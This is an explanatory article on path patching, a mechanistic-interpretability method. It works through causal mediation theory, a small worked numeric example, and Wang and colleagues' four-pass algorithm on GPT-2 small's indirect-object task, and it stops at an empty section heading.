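# Path Patching: Measuring the Effect That One Transformer Component Has Through Another

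## Transformer components, their connections and activation patching

Path patching is an experimental method for finding out how the parts of a neural network affect one another. It is used in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Researchers apply it mainly to transformers, the architecture of most current language models. The experimenter runs a model on one prompt, replaces the signal that one part passes to another with the signal from a different prompt, and measures how much the model's answer changes. Wang, Variengien and colleagues introduced the method in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) while working out how GPT-2 small, an early and fairly small language model, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", and the model nearly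 always gives it a higher probability than "John".

### The residual stream is a sum

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector called an embedding, to which it adds information about the token's position. It then keeps one running vector for each token position, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The model's components are attention heads and MLP layers (small feed-forward networks). Each component reads the stream, computes a new vector from it, and adds that vector to the stream. At any depth, the stream therefore equals the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier components.

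Suppose that at some position the embedding is *e*, an early attention head has added *a*, and an MLP layer has added *m*. A later component starts by multiplying the stream by a matrix of learned weights, *W*. Leaving normalisation aside for a moment, it receives

*W*(*e* + *a* + *m*) = *We* + *Wa* + *Wm*.

The head's contribution is the separate term *Wa*, no matter how many layers lie in between. If the head had produced *a′* instead, with *e* and *m* unchanged, the later component's input would have shifted by exactly *W*(*a′* − *a*). Path patching depends on this because it lets an experimenter add that shift to the input of one component while every other component still receives the original *a*.

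Holding *m* fixed is a real restriction because the MLP layer may take *a* as part of its input, in which case changing *a* in an ordinary run also changes *m*.

Additivity connects every component to every later one, but some of these connections may have no effect. Elhage and colleagues point out that a head works in a small subspace of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions out of hundreds or thousands, so two heads can easily use separate directions and not interact. In that case *Wa* is close to zero, and replacing *a* makes almost no difference to the later head.

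### What an attention head takes in

Attention heads move information from one token position to another. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads in each. The heads in a layer work in parallel, and each adds its output to the residual stream. Heads are usually labeled by layer and then head, both counted from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9.

To compute its output at a given position, a head multiplies the stream at that position by one matrix to get a query. It multiplies the stream at that position and at each earlier one by two other matrices to get a key and a value for each position. The dot product of the query with each key gives a score, and a softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head then takes the weighted sum of the values, multiplies it by an output matrix, and adds the result to the stream. The queries and keys therefore determine which positions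 the head attends to, and the values determine what it copies from them.

The query, key and value each have their own weight matrix, so a head has three inputs, and an earlier component can affect one of them without the others. Wang and colleagues found a case of each in sentences like the one about Mary and John. At the final "to", earlier heads add a signal to the *query* of a name-copying head, and this signal steers the head's attention away from "John". The *key* of another head at "went" encodes that the preceding token was "John", which draws the head's attention from the second "John" to "went". The *value* of a third head at the second "John" contains the position of the first "John", and the head moves this information to the final "to".

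When the attention weights are held fixed, a head's output is a linear function of its values, so a change in one term of the value input changes the output proportionally. A change in the query or key input goes through the softmax, so its effect also depends on all the other scores.

### MLP layers, layer normalisation and logits

An MLP layer follows the attention heads in each layer of GPT-2 and processes each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a non-linear function (GeLU) to each entry of the result, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the product to the stream. One can calculate exactly what head *a* contributes to the MLP layer's input, but the layer's output does not split into a part due to *a* and a part due to *e*, because the GeLU of a sum is not the sum of the GeLUs. One therefore has to run the MLP layer to find out how a changed input affects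 its output.

Before a component uses the stream, layer normalisation subtracts the vector's mean, divides by a measure of its spread, and applies a learned scaling and shift. Elhage and colleagues show that all of this except the division is a fixed transformation that one can fold into the neighbouring weights. The division multiplies every term by the same number, so *We*, *Wa* and *Wm* remain separate terms. But that number depends on the whole stream, so replacing *a* with *a′* changes it slightly, which slightly rescales every other term. The shift of *W*(*a′* − *a*) is therefore exact only when the scale stays fixed.

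After the last layer, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix to get one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. Because the final stream is also a sum of component outputs, each component contributes its own term to the logits, up to the scale factor that the normalisation applies to all of them.

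### Nodes, edges and paths

A graph helps show how the components connect. Suppose a model has only three components, which run in this order: attention head A, MLP layer M and attention head B. Each component is a node, and so are the model's input (the embeddings) and its output (the logits).

An edge is the contribution of one node's output to one input of a later node. Because everything passes through the sum, an edge can skip over the nodes in between. Head A has edges to M, to B and directly to the output. Counting the edges from the input and the other components in the same way gives ten in all. Treating B's query, key and value inputs separately splits each edge to B, whether from the input, A or M, into three.

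A path is a chain of edges. With B's inputs taken together again, four paths lead from head A to the output:

- A → output
- A → M → output
- A → B → output
- A → M → B → output

The direct path A → output is a single edge. The longest path has three edges, so a signal along it goes through two further computations before reaching the output. Elhage and colleagues showed that in transformers without MLP layers, once the attention weights are fixed, the logits are a sum with one term for each path from input to output. This no longer holds when the graph includes MLP layers. Influence can still travel along each of the four paths from A, but their separate effects need not add up to A's total effect.

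Researchers can choose how finely to divide a model. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) list graphs whose nodes are whole heads and MLP layers, graphs with separate query, key and value nodes, and finer graphs with nodes for single neurons or for each token position. They count about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, which is the total when each head's three inputs are separate and token positions are ignored. The same graph has far more paths than edges. In each layer, a path can skip the heads or enter one of the 12 heads through one of three inputs, which makes 37 options, and it can then skip the MLP layer or go through it. That gives 74 options per layer and, across 12 layers, 74¹², or roughly 3 × 10²², paths from input to output. These are too many to test one at a time, so experiments test single edges, a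 few chosen paths, or large sets of paths at once.

### The indirect-object task

The sentence about Mary and John comes from the indirect object identification task. An opening clause introduces two people, a second clause names one of them again as the giver, and the model has to name the recipient. The recipient, "Mary", is labelled IO, for indirect object, and the first and second mentions of the giver, "John", are labelled S1 and S2, for subject. Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 templates, in both orders of the two names, with random names, places and objects.

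Each original prompt has a counterfactual in which three unrelated random names replace the three mentions. "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" might become "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Sarah gave a drink to". The grammar is the same and the next word should still be a name, but no name is repeated, so there is no way to tell who the recipient is. The counterfactual also contains neither Mary nor John. Replacing an original activation with one from the counterfactual therefore removes both the identity of the names and the fact that one of them occurs twice. Every name is a single token, so the two prompts line up position by position, and an activation from one can be inserted at the same position in the other.

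To score the model's answer, Wang and colleagues used the logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the wrong one:

logit difference = logit("Mary") − logit("John").

A positive value means that the model gives "Mary" the higher probability. The logit difference equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, because the softmax divides both names' exponentiated logits by the same total. Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small's logit difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to a ratio of about 35 to 1, and the model preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time. A component that only made the model more likely to produce some name, raising both logits by the same amount, would not change the logit difference.

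### Node patching

The simplest experiment on such a graph replaces the output of one component and lets the rest of the model respond. This is node patching, though most papers call it activation patching. It takes three runs of the model:

1. Run the model on the counterfactual prompt and store the output of the chosen component.
2. Run it on the original prompt and record the logit difference.
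3. Run it on the original prompt again, but put the stored output in place of the component's own, recompute everything downstream, and record the new logit difference.

The component's effect is the change in logit difference between the second run and the third. If the difference falls from 3.56 to 2.56, for example, the component's normal output added one unit in favour of "Mary". If it rises, that output shifted the logits away from the correct answer.

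Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the procedure in the opposite direction. They run the model on the altered prompt, restore one component's original activation, and measure how much of the correct behaviour that activation can bring back by itself. Putting a counterfactual activation into the original run instead shows what the model loses without the component's usual signal.

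Repeating the experiment for all 144 heads ranks them by effect, with mixed results on the indirect-object task. Zhang and Nanda patched each head at all positions over 500 prompts and counted it as detected if its effect lay at least two standard deviations from the mean. Using the logit difference as the score, they detected only one of the three heads that, according to Wang and colleagues, copy the correct name to the output. They concluded that a full account of the task needs path patching and a good deal of manual inspection. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) patched only the final position and found that the three heads with the largest positive effects were exactly the name-copying ones, 9.9, 9.6 and 10.0. Node patching can evidently find these heads, and Zhang and Nanda's misses are probably partly due to the choice of positions, the altered prompts and the cut-off.

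Even with a perfect ranking of heads, node patching cannot show whether a head affects the output directly or through a later component, or which later component is involved. In the small graph, replacing the output of head A changes the signal on all four of its paths. The output receives the new *a′* directly. M also receives it and computes a different *m*, so B receives a stream in which both terms have changed. The experiment produces one number for the combined effect. That number could be large because A itself added the name "Mary" to the final sum, or because A only supplied a signal that redirected B's attention and B copied the name. Opposing effects can also cancel, so a head that matters along two paths may show hardly any effect.

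## Total, direct and path-specific effects

Splitting the result of a node patch by route requires a definition of the effect along a route. Researchers took this definition from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that studies how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. The definitions come mainly from Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001).

### Direct and indirect effects

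One of Pearl's examples is a drug that treats a disease but gives patients headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, and aspirin affects the disease too. The drug therefore acts on recovery directly and also through aspirin, which is the mediator. Write *x*₀ for no treatment (the reference value) and *x*₁ for treatment. *Z*(*x*) is the amount of aspirin that a patient takes under *x*, and *Y*(*x*, *z*) is the patient's recovery when the treatment is *x* and the aspirin intake is *z*. Pearl compares three changes with the same starting point:

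- Total effect: *Y*(*x*₁, *Z*(*x*₁)) − *Y*(*x*₀, *Z*(*x*₀)). The patient gets the drug and takes whatever aspirin follows from it.
- Natural direct effect: *Y*(*x*₁, *Z*(*x*₀)) − *Y*(*x*₀, *Z*(*x*₀)). The patient gets the drug but takes only as much aspirin as without it.
- Natural indirect effect: *Y*(*x*₀, *Z*(*x*₁)) − *Y*(*x*₀, *Z*(*x*₀)). The patient gets no drug but takes as much aspirin as the drug would have led to.

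Natural direct and indirect effects differ from the controlled direct effect, for which the experimenter gives every patient the same chosen dose of aspirin. Fixing the dose blocks the route through aspirin. There is no controlled indirect effect, because the direct route contains no variable that one could hold fixed to block it. Pearl instead defines the natural indirect effect by leaving the treatment at its reference value and changing only the aspirin.

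The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in a linear system, but in a nonlinear one both can be zero even when the total is not. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when given a drug that works only in combination with aspirin. The drug does nothing without aspirin, so the natural direct effect is zero. If aspirin also does nothing without the drug, the natural indirect effect is zero too, even though the treatment works.

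Pearl proves that the total effect of going from *x*₀ to *x*₁ always equals the indirect effect of that change minus the direct effect of the reverse change, from *x*₁ to *x*₀. If recovery counts as 1 and illness as 0, the indirect effect is 0 for the patient who needs both drugs. The reverse direct effect is −1, because taking the drug away while the aspirin stays undoes the recovery. The total effect is therefore 0 − (−1) = 1.

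### Mediation inside a language model

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied these definitions to GPT-2 and several other language models. The treatment is a change to the prompt, the mediator is a neuron or attention head, and the outcome is a measure of gender bias in the model's next-word probabilities. For the prompt "The nurse said that", the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she" was about 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised this ratio to about 13.1. They expressed effects as proportional changes, so the total effect for this prompt was 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

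They measured a neuron's natural direct effect by changing "nurse" to "man" while holding the neuron at its value for "nurse". They measured its natural indirect effect by keeping "nurse" and giving the neuron its value for "man", which is node patching. For attention heads, they used different sentences, changed the pronoun "she" to "he", and intervened on the heads' attention weights. Patching 10 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small had as large an effect as patching all of them.

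These effects still combine all the paths downstream of the mediator. Vig and colleagues named path-specific effects as a promising next step, and Pearl had defined them in his 2001 paper.

### The four-path example

A small network with definite numbers makes it easier to see what a path-specific effect is. It has the same shape as the graph of A, M and B in the previous section. A sender outputs a number *s*. A middle component doubles it, a receiver adds the two signals and applies a rectifier (which replaces negative numbers with zero), and the output is the sum of all three:

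*m* = 2*s*

*r* = max(0, *s* + *m* − 3)

*y* = *s* + *m* + *r*

On the original input *s* is 2, so *m* = 4, *r* = 3 and *y* = 9. On the counterfactual input *s* is 0, so *m*, *r* and *y* are all 0. The sender's signal can reach the output along four paths: *s*→*y*, *s*→*r*→*y*, *s*→*m*→*y* and *s*→*m*→*r*→*y*.

To find the effect along chosen paths, Pearl goes through the equations one by one and decides for each variable on the right-hand side whether it may change. A variable that feeds in along a chosen edge takes its new value. Every other variable keeps its reference value. For the path *s*→*m*→*r*→*y* alone, the equations become

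*m* = 2*s*

*r* = max(0, 2 + *m* − 3)

*y* = 2 + 4 + *r*.

The receiver and the output still get the original *s* = 2, and the output also gets the original *m* = 4. Setting *s* to 0 now gives *m* = 0, *r* = 0 and *y* = 6, a drop of 3. Holding *m* fixed everywhere would not have worked, because *m* has to change for the receiver and stay the same for the output.

The same procedure gives the other path effects:

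| Paths carrying the counterfactual signal | *s* as added to *y* | *m* as added to *y* | *r* | *y* | Drop in *y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 4 | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| All four (node patch of the sender) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| *s*→*y* | 0 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| *s*→*r*→*y* | 2 | 4 | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| *s*→*m*→*y* | 2 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| *s*→*m*→*r*→*y* | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 3 |

The reference here is the original input. In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023), Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues use the same convention and show that, under it, the output of a path-patched network matches Pearl's construction exactly.

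### Why the path effects sum to 11

The four separate drops are 2, 2, 4 and 3, which add up to 11, but replacing the signal on all four paths at once lowers *y* by only 9.

The excess comes from the receiver. Changing only the *s* it receives lowers *r* from 3 to 1. Changing only its *m* would lower *r* from 3 to −1, but the rectifier stops it at 0. The two changes made separately therefore lower *r* by 2 and 3, a total of 5. Made together, they lower it by only 3, because *r* starts at 3 and cannot go below zero. This difference of 2 accounts for the whole excess, since the two paths that avoid the receiver contribute 2 and 4 whatever else changes.

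Without the rectifier, the path effects add up exactly to the effect of the node patch. If *r* = *s* + *m* − 3, the original output is still 9, but the counterfactual output is −3, so the node patch now lowers *y* by 12. The effect of each path is the change in *s*, which is 2, times the weights along the path. The four effects are 2, 2, 4 and 4, which also add up to 12.

Switching the paths one after another, and leaving each one switched, makes the effects add up. The drops then always total 9, but their sizes depend on the order. If *s*→*r*→*y* is switched before *s*→*m*→*r*→*y*, the drop is 2 for the first path and 1 for the second. In the opposite order, the drop is 3 for *s*→*m*→*r*→*y* and 0 for *s*→*r*→*y*.

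The path effects also change if the experiment is reversed, starting from the counterfactual input and restoring the original signal along one path at a time. The gains are 2 for *s*→*y*, 0 for *s*→*r*→*y*, 4 for *s*→*m*→*y* and 1 for *s*→*m*→*r*→*y*. They sum to 7, which this time is less than the total effect of 9. The gain for *s*→*r*→*y* is 0 because an *s* of 2 is too small to bring the receiver above its threshold of 3 without the input from *m*.

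### Interaction in real models

In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) analyse this mismatch for patched transformer components. They split the total effect into a part that the component produces alone, a part that the paths bypassing it produce alone, and an interaction that appears only when both carry the original signal.

In the four-path example, restoring only the component *m* in the counterfactual run raises *y* from 0 to 5. Restoring everything except *m* raises it to 2, and restoring everything, including *m*, raises it to 9, so the interaction is 9 − 5 − 2 = 2. Replacing *m* in the original run lowers *y* from 9 to 2. This drop of 7 equals the 5 from restoring *m* alone plus the interaction of 2. These results agree with Pearl's theorem, since the total effect of 9 equals the indirect effect of 7, measured in the original run, plus the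 direct effect of 2, measured in the counterfactual run.

The names for these quantities often cause confusion. Under Pearl's definition, the natural indirect effect through *m* is 7 if the original input is the reference and 5 if the counterfactual input is. Vaidyanathan and colleagues always call the 7 the natural indirect effect and the 5 the "pure" indirect effect. "Pure" is the older word. Robins and Greenland defined a "pure direct effect" in 1992, and Pearl adopted their definition but renamed it "natural", according to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015).

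Vaidyanathan and colleagues treat the 5 as the effect that flows only through the component and the 7 as that effect mixed with interaction. This depends on taking the counterfactual run as the baseline. If the original run is the baseline, the effect through *m* is 7 under Pearl's definition. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) describes the two numbers as measures of necessity and sufficiency. Necessity is how much of the behaviour is lost without the component's original signal, and sufficiency is how much that signal restores by itself.

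How large the interaction is in a language model depends partly on the prompts. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* gives an upper bound for smooth functions:

|interaction| ≤ (change in the component) × (change in what bypasses it) × (greatest curvature of the output function between the runs).

The first two factors are small if the two prompts are nearly alike, and the curvature is zero if the downstream computation is linear over the relevant range.

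This helps to explain why Vig and colleagues found that direct and indirect effects nearly added up to the total for attention heads. Their prompts differed by a single pronoun. They also compared the sum of the effects of patching each head separately with the effect of patching all heads together. Across the GPT-2 models, the two figures differed by 0.7% to 11.3%.

The results for neurons were very different. In GPT-2 small, their separate indirect effects summed to 4.0, while patching all neurons together gave 112.3. The measure probably contributes to this gap, because effects that add in the logit difference multiply in a ratio of probabilities. For example, two neurons that each raise the logit difference by 1 have proportional effects of about 1.7 each when patched separately and 6.4 when patched together, even though they don't interact in the logits.

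Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked GPT-2 small's heads on the indirect-object task in two ways, by the effect of replacing each head in the original run and by the effect of restoring it in the counterfactual run. How well the two rankings agreed depended heavily on the counterfactual. The correlation between them was 0.919 when the counterfactual only swapped the two names, but it fell to 0.509 when the counterfactual used three unrelated names, as Wang and colleagues' does, and to 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 medium. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also patched all 144 heads of GPT-2 small at once, which lowered the logit difference by 3.68. Patching only the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues had identified as the circuit lowered it by more. With interactions this large, adding up the effects of individual components does not give the effect of the whole set.

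### The recanting witness

Outside neural networks, it may be impossible to learn a path-specific effect no matter how much data is available. In *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) worked out when this happens. They consider AZT, a harsh AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia and headaches. Doctors treat the pneumonia with antibiotics, and patients take painkillers for the headaches. The drug, pneumonia, antibiotics and painkillers all affect survival directly, but headaches affect it only through the painkillers.

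Suppose we want to know how AZT would affect survival if antibiotic use stayed as it would have been without AZT. We then need two values for each patient's pneumonia. We use the value it would have with AZT for its direct effect on survival, and the value it would have without AZT for its effect on antibiotic use. No trial shows both values for the same patient, because a patient either receives AZT or doesn't.

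Avin and colleagues prove that even a complete set of experiments cannot fill this gap. Put in terms of pneumonia, their counterexample has three equally common types of patient and two possible worlds:

| Patient type | World 1, without AZT | World 1, with AZT | World 2, without AZT | World 2, with AZT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | pneumonia | healthy | healthy | healthy |
| Second | healthy | pneumonia | healthy | pneumonia |
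| Third | healthy | pneumonia | pneumonia | pneumonia |

In both worlds, a trial would find pneumonia in a third of patients without AZT and two thirds of patients with it. But the drug changes the condition of every patient in World 1 and of only a third of patients in World 2. The path-specific effect depends on the combination of conditions each patient would have with and without the drug, so it can differ between worlds that no experiment can distinguish.

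A variable like pneumonia is called a recanting witness because it acts like a witness who changes their story, behaving along one route as if the patient had received the drug and along another as if they had not. A variable is a recanting witness if a chosen path leads to it from the cause, and both a chosen and an unchosen path lead from it to the outcome. When such a variable exists, experiments cannot in general determine the effect along the chosen paths, except in linear models. Without one, experiments can determine the effect as long as no hidden factor influences several variables at once. The effect of AZT with painkiller use held at its no-AZT level has no recanting witness, since headaches affect survival only through painkiller use.

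In the four-path example, *m* is a recanting witness for two of the paths. Isolating *s*→*m*→*y* requires giving the output *m* = 0 and the receiver *m* = 4, and isolating *s*→*m*→*r*→*y* requires swapping those values. Pearl used *s*→*m*→*r*→*y*, in the same graph without the edge *s*→*y*, as an example of an effect that cannot be identified from data. *m* is not a recanting witness for *s*→*y* or *s*→*r*→*y* because it keeps its original value throughout.

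In a neural network, the experimenter can compute both values. They run the middle component on *s* = 2 to get 4 and on *s* = 0 to get 0, then pass one number to the output and the other to the receiver. The weights are the same in both runs, and the first run doesn't affect the second. Vig and colleagues note that one can observe the same sentence under any intervention, which is impossible with a patient. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extend the idea to whole networks by copying the graph until every path has its own input.

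Node patching in a transformer already depends on this freedom. The experimenter takes a head's output from a run in which all earlier components have counterfactual values and inserts it into a run in which those components send their original values to everything else. The earlier components are recanting witnesses because the residual stream carries their outputs both into the head and around it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues take this as a reason to suspect that patching fails to isolate a component's own contribution. But the recanting witness is a problem of missing data, and a network has no missing data. Interaction is a separate problem, because the path effects in the four-path example still sum to 11 even though every value can be computed under every intervention.

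## The path-patching algorithm, pass by pass

In path patching, an experimenter gives a component its counterfactual value along one route and its original value along all the others. Wang and colleagues do this in a transformer with four forward passes, which they call A to D. The procedure needs an original prompt, a counterfactual prompt, a sender and a set of receivers. The sender is an attention head. Each receiver is either the query, key or value input of a later head, or the final residual stream, from which the model computes the logits.

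### The four passes

Pass A runs the model on the counterfactual prompt and stores the sender's output. Pass B runs the model on the original prompt and stores the output of every head and the logit difference.

Pass C runs the original prompt again. The experimenter replaces the sender's output with its output from pass A and fixes every other head's output to what it was in pass B. The MLP layers and layer normalisations compute as usual. At each receiver, the experimenter records the query, key or value that the model computes.

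The recorded value does not affect later computation in pass C, because the receiving head's output is also held at its original value. If that output were recomputed in pass C, the measurement would also include the sender's direct effect on the logits, since the sender's counterfactual output is still in the residual stream. Pass D therefore runs the original prompt again with the sender's original output. It replaces only the receiver inputs with the values recorded in pass C and recomputes everything after them. The effect is the logit difference in pass B minus that in pass D.

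```
path_patch(x_orig, x_new, h, R):

    # Pass A
    run the model on x_new
        store new[h], the output of the sender h

    # Pass B
    run the model on x_orig
        store orig[k], the output of every head k
        store the logit difference, LD_orig

    # Pass C
    run the model on x_orig, but
        set the output of h to new[h]
        set the output of every other head k to orig[k]
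        recompute MLP layers and layer norms
        store saved[r], the value computed at each receiver r in R

    # Pass D
    run the model on x_orig, but
        set each receiver r in R to saved[r]
        recompute everything else
        store the logit difference, LD_patched

    return LD_orig - LD_patched
```

In their published algorithm, Wang and colleagues repeat pass C for each receiver. Running it once gives the same values, because no receiver can influence another when all the heads are frozen.

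### One signal through all four passes

In the indirect-object task, name-mover heads copy the recipient's name to the output, and S-inhibition heads (S for "subject") steer the name-movers away from the repeated name. In this example, the sender is S-inhibition head 8.6, and the receiver is the query of name-mover 9.9 at the final "to". The original prompt is the sentence about Mary and John, and the counterfactual is the one about Alice, Tom and Sarah.

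In pass A, the model runs on a sentence in which no name occurs twice. The output of head 8.6 at "to" therefore contains no information about John or the position of an earlier mention. The experimenter stores this output vector. In pass B, the model runs on the original sentence, where head 8.6 and the other three S-inhibition heads place an average of 0.51 of their attention on the second "John".

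In pass C, the computation through layer 7 is the same as in pass B. In layer 8, the stored vector from pass A replaces the output of head 8.6 at "to", while the other eleven heads keep their original outputs. The layer's MLP then computes a new output from the changed stream. The stream that reaches head 9.9 at "to" therefore differs from the original in only two terms, the outputs of 8.6 and the MLP. The experimenter records the query that 9.9 computes from this stream.

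In pass D, head 8.6 and the MLP layer after it produce their original outputs again. Only head 9.9's query at "to" is different. The head compares the new query with its original keys, and because the query no longer contains the signal against "John", some attention can move from "Mary" to the first "John". The head then copies less of "Mary" into the stream. The last MLP layers and the heads in layers 10 and 11 respond to this change, and the logit difference falls.

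The signal from head 8.6 must therefore reach the receiver, head 9.9, without passing through another head. From there it can take any path to the output, including paths through later heads that compensate for the loss.

An experimenter can also measure something other than the logits in pass D. When Wang and colleagues patched all four S-inhibition heads into the name-movers' queries at once, the name-movers' attention to the first mention of the subject rose and their attention to the recipient fell. This supports their account of the mechanism more directly than a drop in the logit difference, which many different changes in a query could cause.

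### Keys, values and the final stream

The same four passes can test the key and value inputs of head 9.9 at "Mary", but the experimenter has to replace the sender's output at "Mary" instead of at "to". Only attention heads move information between token positions, and every head's output is fixed in pass C, so a change to the sender's output stays at the position where it was made. Replacing the output of 8.6 at "to" can therefore alter the query of 9.9 at "to", but not the key or value at "Mary".

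If the receiver is the key at "Mary", pass D changes one attention score, and the softmax then redistributes the head's attention over all positions. If the receiver is the value at "Mary", the head's attention weights don't change, and the change in the value is scaled by the weight on "Mary". Name-movers place about 0.59 of their attention on the recipient on average, so a bit more than half of the change would reach the head's output.

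Wang and colleagues tested only the queries of the name-movers. They argued that the recipient's name comes early in the sentence, so its key probably contains little that is specific to the task, and that the value seems simply to copy the name. The argument about keys is strong because a key depends only on the tokens up to its own position. Both names first appear before either is repeated, so the keys at those first mentions can't encode which name the sentence will repeat.

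For other heads, the choice of input can change the sign of the result. Two early heads, 0.1 and 3.0, appear to promote the correct answer through the S-inhibition heads' values and suppress it through their keys. Patching both inputs together would have let these effects partly cancel.

The positions in Wang and colleagues' experiments follow from the same rule:

| Receiver | Position of sender output and receiver |
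|---|---|
| Final residual stream | final "to" |
| Queries of the name-mover heads | final "to" |
| Values of the S-inhibition heads | second "John" |
| Keys of the S-inhibition heads | second "John" |
| Keys of the heads that attend from the second "John" to "went" | "went" |

When the receiver is the final residual stream, pass D is redundant. Only the last normalisation and the unembedding follow the receiver, so pass C already produces the logits the experimenter wants. This version measures what Wang and colleagues call a head's direct effect on the logits.

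### "Direct" includes the MLP layers

Wang and colleagues count a path from sender to receiver as direct if it goes through residual connections and MLP layers but not through another attention head. One MLP layer lies between heads 8.6 and 9.9. The signal can pass through it or skip it, so the direct effect covers two routes. In GPT-2, a sender in layer *i* and a receiver in layer *j* have *j* − *i* MLP layers between them, which gives 2^(*j* − *i*) routes. There are 8 routes from 7.3 to name-mover 10.0 and 128 from 0.1 to 7.3.

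The four-path example shows how much this can matter. Here the sender *s* and the receiver *r* stand for attention heads, and the middle component *m* stands for an MLP layer. In pass C, *s* is 0, so *m* recomputes to 0. The receiver gets 0 + 0 − 3, which the rectifier sets to 0. In pass D, *s* and *m* return to 2 and 4, so *y* = 2 + 4 + 0 = 6, a drop of 3 from the original 9. If the experimenter instead freezes *m* at 4 in pass C, the receiver gets 0 + 4 − 3 = 1, and *y* drops by only 2.

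The difference is larger when the receiver is the output. Setting *s* to 0 while freezing *r* at 3 and recomputing *m* gives *y* = 0 + 0 + 3 = 3.

| Treatment of *m* in pass C | Effect of *s* through *r* | Effect of *s* directly on *y* |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputed, as for an MLP layer | 3 | 6 |
| Frozen, as for an attention head | 2 | 2 |

The upper row adds up to 9, the effect of the node patch, because every path from *s* is counted in one of the two effects and the output is a plain sum. The lower row adds up to only 4 because neither effect includes a path through *m*. To cover those paths, the experimenter has to treat *m* as a receiver too. Its effect is 7, which brings the sum to 11, as in the previous section.

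Published descriptions do not always make the convention clear. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, applied path patching to the larger GPT-2 medium. In their step-by-step summary, they restore all downstream components except the receivers, which taken literally would freeze the MLP layers. They explain elsewhere in the paper that they recompute the MLP layers, as Wang and colleagues did, so someone who implemented only the summary would measure a different quantity.

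Recomputing the MLP layers suits a study whose nodes are attention heads, because it assigns every influence of one head on another to some pair of heads, including influence that passes through an MLP layer. But a large effect does not show whether the sender's output reaches the receiver directly or through an MLP layer. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small could still do the task after they removed any single MLP layer except the first, but not after they removed all the MLP layers after the first. The first MLP layer comes right after heads such as 0.1. Path patching in this form would not show whether an effect from 0.1 to an S-inhibition head depended largely on that layer.

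The convention also separates path patching from direct logit attribution, a measure with a similar name that takes less compute. *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for the open-source interpretability library TransformerLens, uses direct logit attribution on the same task. This method multiplies a component's output by the unembedding matrix, treating the last normalisation as approximately linear, so it measures only the term that the component itself adds to the logits. In the four-path example that term is 2, while path patching from *s* to the output gives 6 when *m* is an MLP layer.

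### Several receivers at once

Wang and colleagues often patched a sender into a group of heads at once. For example, replacing the queries of all three name-movers together measures the sender's effect through the group, which may not equal the sum of its effects through each head separately.

Apart from the interactions described in the previous section, the cause is pass D. Name-movers 9.6 and 9.9 are in the layer before 10.0. If 9.9 is the only receiver, its changed output can reach the query of 10.0. If 10.0 is also a receiver, pass D overwrites that query with the value from pass C, in which 9.9 still had its original output, so the joint experiment blocks 9.9's influence on the query.

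Blocking such a route can make the effect smaller. In the four-path example, suppose *m* and *r* are both attention heads and both receivers. Pass C records *m* = 0 and *r* = 1, where *r* is computed with *m* frozen at 4. Pass D inserts both values and gives *y* = 2 + 0 + 1 = 3, a drop of 6. If *m* is the only receiver, *r* recomputes from *m* = 0 and falls to 0, so *y* drops by 7 instead of 6.

When Wang and colleagues studied what kind of information the S-inhibition heads send, they used node patching, replacing the heads' output for everything downstream. They chose this method because later name-movers depend on earlier ones, and ignoring that dependence would have distorted the result.

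### Prompt pairs and averaging

The two prompts in a pair line up token by token, but different pairs can have different layouts. Wang and colleagues' templates put the second mention of the subject at different positions, so the code has to look up that position for each prompt before it replaces anything.

They averaged each effect over more than 200 pairs. A handful is too few because the logit difference varies widely between prompts. On the eight prompts in the TransformerLens tutorial, GPT-2 small's logit difference averages 3.55 but ranges from 1.72 to 5.77. For a sentence about Dan and Sid, it is 1.72 when Dan is the recipient and 5.28 when Sid is. If a patch's effect varied as much between prompts as these values do, its average would have a standard error of about 0.5 over eight pairs and 0.1 over 200. Effects probably vary less than that, since each compares two runs on the same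 prompt. But some of the heads of interest change the logit difference by only a few per cent, so even a smaller error could obscure their effects.

The tutorial includes every sentence twice, once with each person as the recipient. This balances out preferences for particular names. According to TransformerLens, the bias of the last normalisation alone raises the logit of "John" by about 1 relative to "Mary".

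The size of an effect also depends on the kind of counterfactual. Wang and colleagues used three unrelated names, so a patch that removed all the relevant information would bring the average logit difference close to zero. Merullo and colleagues used 1,000 examples and changed only the giver, such as from "Robert gave a ring to" to "Matthew gave a ring to". The other name becomes the correct answer in these pairs, so a complete replacement would reverse the logit difference, a change of about twice its original value. So the same percentage drop is a smaller share of the possible effect in Merullo and colleagues' experiments than in Wang and colleagues'.

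### Frozen or recomputed normalisation

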